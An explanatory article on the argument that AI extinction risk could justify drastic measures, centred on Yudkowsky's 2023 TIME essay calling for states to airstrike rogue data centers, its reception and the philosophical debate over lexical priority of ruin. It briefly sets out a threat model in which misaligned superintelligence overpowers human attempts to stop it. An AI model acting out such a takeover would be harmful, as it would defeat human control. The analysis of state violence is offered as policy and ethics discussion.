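# Drastic measures to avert AI ruin and the 2023 data-center airstrike controversy

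## The argument from ruin and why critics say it proves too much

Some AI researchers and campaigners believe that future AI systems could kill everyone on Earth, and that governments should stop anyone from building them. Enforcing such a ban could require measures that are normally forbidden, such as mass surveillance, coercion of states that refuse a treaty, or military attack. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in TIME magazine that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. A *rogue data center* is a large computing facility that trains AI in defiance of an international ban. Critics answer that a belief in looming extinction can justify almost anything, so the reasoning behind it must contain a mistake.

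### Training, data centers and chips

A modern AI system consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which no engineer writes by hand. To build a language model, engineers arrange billions of these numbers into a repetitive mathematical structure, then run a fairly simple algorithm that adjusts them over trillions of words. This process, called a *training run*, takes months, as Kraus (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from raw text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it learns among other things to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Much of the fear about AI starts from the fact that nobody can work out how the finished system will behave by reading its weights.

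*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some company executives openly plan to build it. The worry is that training a system to succeed also gives it goals its makers did not choose, and that a superintelligence with such goals could defeat any attempt to stop it. AI systems that do AI research could also leave less time to notice a problem.

Training runs take place in *data centers*, which are buildings or campuses full of specialized chips. The largest use as much electricity as a big city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for San Diego. The largest by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has the equivalent of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI.

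Most proposals to control AI begin with those chips. Yudkowsky gives the reason in an April 2026 essay, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. There is plenty of land for data centers. If one company closed, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed, and if the researcher who was about to make the next advance dropped out, somebody else would make a different one a few months later. Chips, however, are scarce, and buyers want more than Nvidia can sell. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make *compute*, the processing power used to train and run AI, easier to govern than data or algorithms:

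- Large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them.
- A supplier can refuse to hand over a physical object, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm.
- Inspectors can count chips and measure what they do.
- A small number of firms dominate key steps in making them.

A government looking for a hidden AI project would do better to track chips from the factory than to search for suspicious buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such searches as difficult.

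This lever may weaken. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI report, warns that countries could start making their own chips and that dangerous work may need less compute over time. There are recent signs of the latter. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring compute, since unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous.

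### Ruin and the case for precaution

*Ruin* is a loss from which there is no recovery. The standard example is a gambler who loses everything and so cannot keep playing.

Suppose a bettor plays a very favorable game, with a 60% chance of winning each round at even money, and stakes everything every time. After ten rounds, a starting sum of $100 has grown to about $619 on average. But that average comes from about six cases in a thousand, in which the bettor holds $102,400, while in the other 994 the bettor has nothing left to stake. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, gave the general result. If *q* is the chance of winning a round, staking everything maximizes expected capital after *N* rounds, at (2*q*)<sup>*N*</sup> times the starting sum. But the chance of not having gone broke by then is only *q*<sup>*N*</sup>, which shrinks toward zero as *N* grows, so a bettor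 who never stops goes broke with probability one.

Kelly added, however, that if the game ends after a fixed number of rounds, the right stake depends on how the bettor weighs being broke against having a fortune. The mathematics shows that a bet with a good average payoff can still make ruin nearly certain, but it does not determine how bad ruin is.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, applied the idea from gambling to public policy. They argue that a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin looks reasonable once, but a society that accepts it once has no obvious reason to refuse it the next time. After ten thousand independent exposures, the chance of ruin is about 63%, and it approaches certainty as the exposures continue. They conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if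 it were inevitable. The arithmetic doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because a risk that people run only once stays at one in ten thousand. Even with repeated risks, the total does not approach certainty if each new risk is sufficiently smaller than the one before.

Taleb and colleagues next argue that permanent destruction is in effect an infinite harm. Multiplying that harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. Cost-benefit analysis therefore breaks down, and the burden of proving safety moves to whoever proposes the risky activity. They confine this rule to harms that are both global and irreversible. They apply it to genetically modified crops, which can spread, but not to small-scale nuclear energy, where an accident stays local. They do not discuss AI, but a machine that could kill everyone would meet their test, since human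 extinction is one of their own examples of ruin.

Taleb and colleagues argue that a threat of ruin does not justify every countermeasure. They write that people often mistake local harm for ruin, and that even when the threat is real, an intervention can create new risks to the whole system. They prefer to remove the activity that produces the danger. By that reasoning, ending a training run is a sound precaution, but fighting a war to end it would create a new hazard.

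### The five premises

The argument for drastic measures needs more than precaution. A *drastic measure* is a means of prevention that would normally be forbidden, and the case for using one runs as follows:

1. Ruin outranks every other harm.
2. Unrestricted AI development carries a serious chance of ruin.
3. A given drastic measure would lower the total chance of ruin.
4. No milder measure would do as well.
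5. Those who would use the measure have the standing to do so.

Therefore they may use it, or even must.

Much of the critics' alarm comes from premise 1, which gives ruin *lexical priority*: any reduction in the chance of ruin counts for more than any amount of lesser harm. Someone who defends the use of force normally has to show *proportionality*, meaning that the harm done is not excessive in relation to the harm averted. The argument has no proportionality premise because premise 1 makes it redundant. If no amount of lesser harm can outweigh a reduction in the chance of ruin, then no amount is excessive. A war that killed a million people would be proportionate even if it lowered the chance of extinction by only one in a million, or one in a billion.

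The word "total" in premise 3 also means that a defender has to count the risks the measure itself creates. An attack that delayed superintelligence but set off a nuclear war might leave humanity in more danger than before. Premise 4 requires *necessity*, so it fails if export controls or a voluntary treaty would achieve the same reduction in risk. Premise 5 requires *legitimacy*, the standing to use force or make binding rules. Without it, the argument would support action by a lone bomber as well as by an alliance of states.

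The argument also has to be made separately for each measure. For example, surveillance of every computer user might lower the danger but still fail premise 4, because monitoring chip factories would work just as well. If all five premises hold, it follows fairly directly that taking the measure is permissible. Showing that it is a duty requires the further assumption that it is wrong not to lower a chance of ruin when one can.

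### The critics' reversal

An argument *proves too much* when its reasoning would also establish a conclusion nobody should accept. In *The Hinge of History*, Singer (2021) raises this worry about treating extinction as humanity's overriding concern. Singer writes that this view can shrink present problems to almost nothing and end up "justifying almost anything" that improves the odds of survival. Singer's historical example is Marx, whose vision of communism as the goal of all history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, though Marx never foresaw a regime of terror. Singer does not accuse anyone now worried about extinction of favoring atrocities, and recommends measures that also help people alive today, such as education and relief from poverty.

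The reversal is logically valid. If the five premises together lead to an unacceptable conclusion, then at least one of them is false. But this leaves open which premise to give up, and critics and defenders choose differently. Singer disputes premise 1, while an exchange about surveillance concerned the later premises. The writer Phil Torres had argued that longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly in deciding what to do now, commits its followers to intrusive mass surveillance. *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* accepts the concern with existential risk but rejects the surveillance. It argues that such risks have so far come largely from state militaries and large companies, so a system for watching everybody misjudges the threat.

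Readers who commented on a copy of Singer's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum raised further objections. One argued that someone could have told the young Singer, who campaigned against factory farming, that concern for billions of suffering animals might also justify terrible acts, and that Singer would rightly have been unmoved. That reply has some force against the historical comparisons, but it overlooks premise 1's claim that extinction outranks every other harm. A person can care a great deal about farm animals without ranking their suffering that way. Another reader proposed a moral view that gives very high priority to preventing atrocities but forbids committing one, even to prevent a greater one. Someone who held this view could agree that extinction is the worst outcome and still reject the conclusion.

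The reversal also depends on a judgment that critics seldom spell out. Most people find bombing a data center abhorrent, but they picture a building that stores email and runs chatbots. To use the reversal against someone who accepts Premise 2, a critic has to say that the measure would be wrong *even if* the building had a serious chance of killing everyone. That is easy to say of permanent surveillance of all humanity or a nuclear first strike, but much harder to say of a single conventional strike on an empty building after every negotiation has failed.

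### Why ugly implications do not make AI safe

A weaker inference closely resembles the reversal. It says that if AI could cause human extinction, people might have grounds for violence, and since violence is unacceptable, AI cannot cause human extinction. Logicians call this the appeal to consequences. Yudkowsky mocks it in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* by supposing that the laws of physics check whether a situation could be used to argue for violence and, if so, prevent it from arising.

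What a superintelligence would do depends on how engineers build it and what it can do. What people may do about it also depends on moral principles and practical judgments. A horrifying conclusion is a good reason to re-examine those principles, because moral reactions are part of the evidence for them. But moral reactions are not evidence about how a machine would behave, just as the cruelty of quarantine is not evidence that a disease isn't contagious. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with 1945, when many people feared that if every country acquired nuclear weapons, someone would eventually use them. That belief led to an international effort against proliferation and did not oblige anyone to attack the owners of uranium mines.

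Yudkowsky does not name anyone who makes the inference in this simple form, and Singer does not make it. Singer allows that the present may be a decisive moment in history and asks what people should do if it is. A more careful critic can also argue that beliefs that have inspired violence deserve closer examination before anyone acts on them. People would then need stronger evidence before acting, but the size of the danger would not change.

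The size of the risk is disputed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, spoke that year of a 20% chance of catastrophe. These figures don't all measure the same thing, since a catastrophe need not mean extinction, and they are opinions about a kind of AI that nobody has tested.

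Kraus identifies three open questions behind the case for doom. The first is how hard it would be to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, especially if earlier AI systems can help with the research. The second is whether a system with the wrong goals could overpower humanity, since intelligence is not the same as power and billions of people, and perhaps billions of other AI systems, could resist it. The third is whether governments might act before such a system exists, as job losses or attacks raise public alarm. Kraus finds the case unproven on all three counts, but adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

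Even if every expert accepted premise 2, that the chance of ruin is serious, the other four premises would still need a defense. Accepting premise 2 therefore does not commit anyone to surveillance, coercion or attack.

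## What the 2023 TIME essay said and how it was read

Yudkowsky wrote his TIME essay in reply to the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on March 14, 2023. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every important developer, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

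The institute dates the letter March 22, but it seems to have become public about a week later. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reports more than 1,100 signatures by the night of March 28. Yudkowsky's answer, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which TIME posted at 6:01 p.m. on March 29, described the letter as published that day. He recalls in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that the magazine gave him one day to write it because the subject would no longer be topical after that.

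Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was better than none, but he refused to sign the letter calling for one because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. If anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, he wrote, the most likely result was the death of everyone on Earth. Researchers had needed more than sixty years to go from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that learning to build a superintelligence safely could easily take another thirty. They would also have to succeed on the first attempt, since a failure would leave nobody to try again. On that reasoning, a ban needs to last until somebody solves the problem, and nobody can predict when that will be.

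### The demands in order

Yudkowsky set out what he wanted governments to do in a few paragraphs near the end of the TIME essay:

1. Declare an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. If the United States went first, it should show China that it was not seeking an advantage.
2. Shut down all the large clusters of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI, and all the large training runs.
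3. Set a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train a system, and lower it over the years as better algorithms get more out of each chip. Here he repeated that governments and militaries should get no exception.
4. Make immediate multinational agreements, so that the forbidden work does not move to another country.
5. Track every GPU sold.
6. If intelligence shows that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster, fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".
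7. Stop treating AI as a contest between nations. Make it explicit in diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear states will "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

Yudkowsky considered one exemption, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and not on text from the internet, but said he would drop it immediately if it complicated matters.

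The first five demands apply arms control to chips. The quarrel that followed was almost entirely about the last two. Demand 6 is quite broad as written. It covers any country that has signed no agreement and is building a cluster, whatever the cluster is for. Yudkowsky did not say who would judge the intelligence or order the strike. In demand 7, he ranks two catastrophes and asks governments to act on the ranking. Whether the demand places extinction above any amount of any lesser harm is a separate question.

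### Five possible meanings

Readers have interpreted these sentences as at least five different proposals. Yudkowsky responded to some of these interpretations on Twitter on March 30 and 31, and later copies of the TIME essay include his responses as addenda. He returned to the subject in 2026.

| Possible proposal | The essay | Yudkowsky's later statements |
|---|---|---|
| Private attacks on AI companies or data centers | Absent | Rejected |
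| First use of nuclear weapons | Absent | Denied |
| Strikes on treaty members that cheat | Not stated | Implied |
| Conventional strikes on countries outside the treaty | Proposed | Confirmed |
| Accepting a risk of nuclear retaliation | Proposed | Confirmed |

Only governments could carry out the essay's demands, and nothing in it invites a private person to attack anything. On March 30 Yudkowsky added a distinction between unlawful force and lawful force, which states apply under public rules that people can know in advance and avoid triggering. His example was a city councilor who enforces building restrictions that Yudkowsky thinks are wrong. He accepts that the councilor's power ultimately rests on guns, but he does not endorse shooting the councilor. He did not claim that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong, and he allowed that one could make a case for John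 Brown, who took up arms against American slavery.

On March 31 Yudkowsky denied having suggested nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign. In the nuclear exchange he had in mind, the other country would use nuclear weapons first, in response to a conventional attack on its data center. He said that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him, and in 2026 he called it one of the great triumphs of the period since the Second World War. He also pointed out that a conventional missile is enough to destroy a building full of chips.

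The essay's wording supports him, because to "run some risk" of an exchange is different from starting one. But the sentence leaves unclear who would fire first, and it comes straight after a clause about "a full nuclear exchange", so a hurried reader could easily take it for a nuclear threat.

The same addendum is in one respect more alarming than the essay. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine that Britain, the United States and China had come to believe that large training runs might annihilate everyone, and that Russia was building a large GPU cluster. Those governments, he wrote, would not think it in their interest to let Russia go ahead, even if Russia were certain to answer a strike with nuclear weapons. In the essay, he had asked allied states to accept only "some risk" of a nuclear exchange.

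He made a similar point in 2026 about North Korea, which he said had around 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he would have diplomats warn it to shut the site down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. He did not expect North Korea to retaliate with nuclear bombs, since that would end badly for its rulers, but he would not let the risk prevent the strike.

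Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence is about "a country outside the agreement". It does not deal with a treaty member that cheats, the case most people think of when they hear the word "enforcement". Yudkowsky presumably accepts force against members too. On March 30 he wrote that an effective treaty may mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people outright, and in 2026 he described the airstrike as an answer to anybody who "tried to defy the ban".

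Yudkowsky did propose strikes on countries outside the treaty, and he never withdrew the idea. He agreed with critics that most international agreements, including the one against the spread of nuclear weapons, bind only the states that sign them. He wrote that an alliance announcing it would attack a non-signatory would be "extraordinary", but he saw a precedent in Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He defended the idea by arguing that a plan requiring every country's signature could never work. He narrowed the target, however, from any GPU cluster in such a country to a data center that "might kill everyone on Earth". He also wrote of destroying it "preemptively". In the ethics of war, a *pre-emptive* attack usually means one that forestalls an imminent assault. An attack on a site still under construction is usually called *preventive*, because it is meant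 to stop a danger that may arise later.

Yudkowsky did not expect any government to adopt the plan. He called it a horrible last resort and said he had spent twenty years trying to create other options.

### The first reactions

The essay's warning came up at a White House briefing on the afternoon of March 30, less than a day after publication. A reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the pause letter. He then cited an expert at MIRI who had warned that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The official transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter in the room. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration had a "comprehensive process" in place and referred to its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from the previous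 October. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies the reporter as its correspondent Peter Doocy and the expert as Yudkowsky. Neither Doocy nor Jean-Pierre mentioned airstrikes.

Journalists who covered the essay itself mentioned the airstrikes. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics quoted the demands on chips and clusters at length, including the airstrike sentence, and summarized Yudkowsky as believing that "we should be prepared to blow up rogue data centers". This summary is blunt but fair, since it keeps both the condition and the word "rogue". Futurism also quoted the airstrike sentence correctly, but said Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", and the article's web address contains the words "bomb datacenters". Neither publication quoted the nuclear sentence.

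Vice built its article around Yudkowsky's ranking of preventing extinction above preventing a nuclear exchange. The headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, is a defensible summary of that view, but the opening is not, because it says Yudkowsky urged the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that continue their research. The article then imagines the United States and China bombing each other's data centers and argues that either attack would start a war that could kill billions. Yudkowsky had imagined the two countries enforcing a ban together, but he had not explained what should happen if China declined to join, and in that case the war Vice described would be a real danger. The article also objected that nuclear weapons already exist and their effects are well known, while the AI he feared was hypothetical. This challenges premise 2, that the chance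 of ruin is serious.

The harshest criticism came from people often called *accelerationists*, who want AI development to go faster and mostly oppose regulating it. An essay in the online publication Pirate Wires, mockingly titled *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, said that Yudkowsky had moved the debate "in the direction of violence". The best-known critic was Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Shapira, who debated the TIME essay's meaning in 2026, remembers Andreessen tweeting soon after its publication that it was a call for violence.

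Andreessen set out his position more fully in a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words on June 6, 2023, according to Guzman's *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’* (2023). According to Aktagon's summary of the manifesto, *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), Andreessen argued that AI is math and code, is not alive and therefore wants nothing. He described the AI safety movement as an apocalypse cult with "extreme beliefs" about airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war, and divided its members into true believers and opportunists who stand to profit from restrictions. He wrote that he would not ordinarily question the true believers' motives but would do so here, partly because they were already calling for physical violence. The charge of violence thus served as a reason to distrust the people who warn about AI, but it has no bearing on his other argument, that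 a machine cannot want anything.

### Objections from people who share the worry

Some of the closest readers took the danger seriously. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one person predicted that the airstrike passage would cause trouble and insisted that it was in no way a call for violence. The commenter argued that treaties with clear limits and known penalties make shooting less likely. Another replied that the passage was "absolutely a call for violence", because a treaty binds only those who join it and Yudkowsky was proposing to bomb a country that had not. This second commenter compared the proposal to a robber's demand for money or your life, and said that people who think such violence is justified should say so openly.

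Others sought a middle position. One called the passage a conditional call for violence, but no more so than a treaty against chemical weapons. Not everyone accepted the comparison with existing treaties. Another commenter observed that states have rarely used force over breaches of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that nobody had seriously proposed risking a nuclear exchange to prevent one. This commenter still thought the proposal made complete sense for someone as certain of doom as Yudkowsky. A third likened the proposal to the case for invading Iraq in 2003, which was plainly a call for violence even though respectable people made it and described it as self-defense.

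The Iraq comparison is the most useful of these because it separates the question of whether a proposal involves violence from the question of whether that violence would be justified. Both camps tended to treat the two as one. People can agree that an airstrike is violent and still disagree about whether a government should ever order this one.

Several commenters objected to the essay's certainty. One wrote that no existing argument was rigorous enough to support the flat claim that everyone will die. Another, who put the risk at about 1%, called the proposals deranged at that level but said nearly everybody would back a ban if the risk were above 50%. Someone replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, enough to justify several decades of safety research. Such research is a much milder measure than an airstrike, so the reply does not justify demand 6.

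One commenter expected the essay to hinder other teams working on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Others answered that cleverer strategies had failed and that it was time to tell the public plainly what Yudkowsky believed.

### The dispute over "bombing data centers"

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In it, he accuses some accelerationists of inventing quotations in which he calls for "bombing datacenters" and "nuking datacenters". He says he used neither phrase. When he objected, they told him he had pretty much said it and the difference was unimportant. He replies that the difference must matter if it is worth lying about.

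He is right about the quotation marks, and "nuking" is false even as a paraphrase. "Bombing" is harder to judge. An airstrike is a bombing, so it is accurate to say that Yudkowsky would have states bomb a data center that defies a ban. But the phrase "bombing data centers" leaves out the states and the ban. It could equally describe a man who attacks one site in his own country with a truck bomb while all the others keep running, which Yudkowsky says he wanted to exclude.

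The accusation of lying probably does not hold for everyone who misread Yudkowsky. Vice printed both disputed sentences in full next to its mistaken summary, which it would be unlikely to do if it meant to deceive readers. Yudkowsky's later descriptions are also somewhat gentler than the essay. In 2026 he wrote of using force to protect a ban that was already working, after diplomacy had failed. The 2023 essay has no diplomatic step between the intelligence report and the airstrike, although it does ask governments to announce their priorities in advance.

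Yudkowsky gives several reasons for having been so explicit about force. Some treaties exist only on paper, and he wanted readers to understand that this one would have to be enforced. He also expected that if he left force out, critics would say he had not realized that somebody might have to enforce his "pretty treaty". In the March 30 addendum, he had appealed to George Orwell's attack on hiding brutal policies behind vague words. He wrote that being frank about the treaty's downsides would help honest opponents argue that it was not worth it.

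His remaining reason is to prevent war by misunderstanding, since a government that knows exactly what will trigger an attack can avoid triggering it. He cites one historical view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic warnings for weakness, and Saddam Hussein is thought to have made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990. Avoiding such mistakes is a good reason for states to be precise once they have adopted such a policy, but a weaker reason for a private writer to be blunt in a magazine, since no foreign government would treat his words as a commitment by the United States.

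### The Shapira and Alioto debate

Days after the attack on Altman's home, Liron Shapira and John Alioto debated the question at length in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, a recording Shapira published. Shapira hosts the program Doom Debates and puts the chance that AI irreversibly ruins the future by 2050 at around 50%. Alioto is an AI engineer who has worked at Microsoft and Google. Both condemned the attack, and Alioto said repeatedly that Yudkowsky bore no blame for it.

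Shapira compared the proposal to a tree of possibilities. On most branches, countries sign the treaty, nobody dares to break it and nobody gets hurt. On one unfortunate branch, somebody defies it and an airstrike follows. He argued that it is misleading to describe the whole tree as a call for violence, because every serious law has a branch like that. Alioto answered that the word "airstrike" implies violence, so a public appeal for one is a call for violence, even if the strike would be lawful and justified. Shapira tested this definition with a rule under which a guard shoots an intruder at a critical site. Alioto agreed that proposing such a rule would also be violent rhetoric, but said the rule was justified. Shapira accepted that the definition was coherent but thought it a strange way to use the words.

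Alioto suggested that Yudkowsky could instead have asked governments to be willing to use "sufficient enforcement". He would have had no complaint about that wording, even though he understood that it could include military intervention. He worried that unstable people might misread talk of airstrikes, and that such talk discredits the cause. Shapira replied that vague wording invites weak penalties, and that a government might happily pay a fine of a billion dollars a year for the chance to build a superintelligence. Alioto's wording would also hide the harm that enforcement might cause, which Yudkowsky, following Orwell, had set out not to do.

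Alioto's better objection was about the policy. He said the airstrike sentence makes no exception for allies, civilians or countries that never signed. If France stayed out of the treaty and filled a building in Paris with GPUs, the text would allow an attack on Paris, even if the chips were only streaming video games. His own rewrite does not fix this, since "sufficient enforcement" contains no exceptions either. Yudkowsky's March 31 addendum partly answers the point about video games by limiting the target to data centers that might kill everyone, but France could still be attacked if the alliance's intelligence were wrong.

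Shapira conceded that if the United States and China alone made a treaty and then bombed data centers in countries that had not signed it, such as Russia or France, that would be "an internationally lawless thing to do", and he had some sympathy with calling it excessively violent. He wanted to defend a treaty that all the major AI powers had joined. Yudkowsky had asked for less agreement, writing in 2023 that a coalition of nuclear states might have to act even if Russia refused to join.

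## Whether ruin outranks every other harm

In the TIME essay, Yudkowsky put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Many people could accept that ranking, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Premise 1 is the much stronger claim that any reduction in the chance of extinction, however small, is worth any number of deaths short of extinction. Critics usually attack this claim, and it isn't obvious that Yudkowsky, or anyone else who wants AI stopped, needs it.

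### What lexical priority means

The name comes from how dictionaries order words. "Azure" comes before "baby" because of its first letter, regardless of the later letters. According to Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher John Rawls coined the term for one way of reconciling competing principles of justice.

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) defines a reason as having lexical priority over some good if it always takes precedence over promoting that good, regardless of the quantity involved. Cardinal Newman, for example, thought that a single minor sin was worse than any amount of worldly suffering. A more familiar example is the belief that killing one innocent person is worse than giving mild headaches to any number of people.

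These examples assume that people know what their choices will bring about. Nobody making decisions about AI knows that, so a defender of premise 1 has to explain how it applies when outcomes are uncertain. One way is to treat ruin as infinitely bad, as Taleb and colleagues did. Smith illustrates the problem with a doctor choosing among three drugs that all cure a fatal disease. The drugs have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. The doctor should obviously choose the safest. But if the patient's death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity, so none counts as better than the others. By the same reasoning, a policy with a 50% chance of causing extinction would be no worse than one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

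Smith avoids this by scoring each outcome on more than one scale, an idea from the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach. For AI, one score could cover ruin and another everything else. Under this *lexical rule*, a government would choose the policy with the lowest total chance of ruin, and would consider deaths, poverty or lost freedom only to break a tie. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* takes a similar approach to severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change. Precaution against ruin can therefore have a coherent mathematical form without infinities.

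### The trouble with very small chances

Under the lexical rule, ties almost never happen, because nearly everything a government does changes the chance of extinction by some tiny amount. Huemer describes the same difficulty for the view that great art outranks all lesser goods. Almost anyone has some chance of producing a masterpiece if paid to try, so on that view all charitable money should go to finding and training artists rather than to relieving poverty. Likewise, if preventing extinction has lexical priority, all charitable money should go to that, and a government could justify a cancer ward only by showing that it made extinction less likely.

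Huemer considers two ways to avoid this result. One is to give ruin priority only when it is certain, but then the rule would hardly ever apply. The other is to give ruin absolute priority only when its chance is above a cutoff, say 1%, and to weigh smaller chances against benefits in the ordinary way. Suppose ten companies each plan a training run with a 0.9% chance of causing ruin. Each run is below the cutoff, so each company may go ahead if the benefits are large enough. But if the risks are independent, the ten runs together carry a chance of about 8.6%, which the rule forbids whatever the benefits. Huemer finds it paradoxical that a theory could permit each of several acts, whether or not the others take place, yet forbid doing them all.

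Smith thinks lexical priority can still be coherent if people ignore sufficiently small risks but judge how small a risk is by how abnormal the outcome would be, not by its probability. Smith doesn't argue that anything has lexical priority. The proposal would not settle much about AI, because people disagree about how abnormal extinction would be. Yudkowsky thinks it is the normal result of building a superintelligence with current methods, while many of his critics think it would be a very abnormal one.

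Ordinary behavior also counts against the lexical rule. Someone who believes that no number of headaches could outweigh a life will still drive to a pharmacy for painkillers, at a slight risk of killing a pedestrian. Societies also accept slight chances of extinction, a far greater loss than one death. They spend modest sums looking for dangerous asteroids rather than putting every spare dollar into the search.

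### Other ways to rank ruin

A government can give extinction enormous weight without giving it lexical priority. To find a policy's *expected value*, it would multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. If the loss from extinction is very large but finite, enough ordinary deaths can outweigh a small enough reduction in the probability of extinction.

The size of that loss depends partly on whose lives count. Extinction would kill the roughly 8 billion people alive today, but the loss could be vastly larger if everyone who might otherwise be born also counts. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that Earth might support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, and calculated that lowering the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. When the loss is that large, treating it as finite leads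 to nearly the same decisions as the lexical rule.

This is the problem philosophers call *fanaticism*, in which a tiny probability of something sufficiently enormous can outweigh any ordinary concern. One response is to put a ceiling on how much value the future can have. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) supports that response with a thought experiment about a future in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely at any one time. It doesn't seem worth giving up that future for a chance at a better one, however good, if doing so carries a 99.9% chance of painless extinction in the near term. If the future's value has a ceiling, so does the loss from extinction, and a sufficiently small probability of extinction no longer outweighs every other concern.

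Other moral theories restrict what people may do to bring about a good result. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) gives an example of an absolute constraint from traditional Roman Catholic moral theology, which holds that nobody may ever intentionally kill an innocent person. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Deontological Ethics* counts such firm prohibitions among the strengths of deontology. An absolute constraint takes lexical priority over preventing ruin, because it forbids the killing even if everyone on Earth will die unless it is carried out.

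The constraint would rule out killing a country's civilians to frighten its government into closing a data center. It is less clear whether it would rule out bombing the data center. Many people who accept the constraint distinguish deaths an attacker intends from deaths the attacker only foresees, and a pilot who aims at the chips may not intend to kill the night staff. Huemer answers that people cannot be completely certain of their own intentions. It is also hard to know who is innocent. An engineer at a rogue data center might know exactly what the machines are for, or might have no idea. If the constraint forbids harming anyone who has even a slight chance of being innocent, it forbids nearly all use of force, including the punishment of criminals.

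*Threshold deontology* is a compromise. Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes a threshold constraint as one that prohibits certain kinds of act, but only up to a certain threshold. It might then be wrong to kill one innocent person to save five, but permissible to do so to save a million. Critics object that any particular number looks arbitrary. The view is still probably closest to what most people believe, but it is awkward for anyone who hopes that moral constraints will rule out drastic measures, because if any harm is great enough to override a constraint, the death of everyone is. The theory leaves unclear how to treat a mere chance of that harm. A policy that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, but 99 times out of 100 it makes no difference to whether humanity survives.

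### An illustrative strike policy

An example with invented numbers shows where these views differ. Suppose a coalition of states adopts a policy of striking rogue data centers. The policy lowers the chance of ruin from AI by *d* but creates a chance *r* of nuclear war. Such a war would kill *D* people on average and has a chance *e* of itself causing ruin.

The war adds *r* × *e* to the total chance of ruin. The lexical rule therefore favors the policy when

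*d* > *r* × *e*.

A government that counts only the 8 billion people now alive would compare expected deaths, and would favor the policy when

*d* × 8 billion > *r* × *D*.

Let *r* be 5%, *e* be 1% and *D* be 2 billion. Then the war adds 0.05% to the chance of ruin and causes 100 million expected deaths. The lexical rule requires *d* to be above 0.05%, while the count of living people requires it to be above 1.25%.

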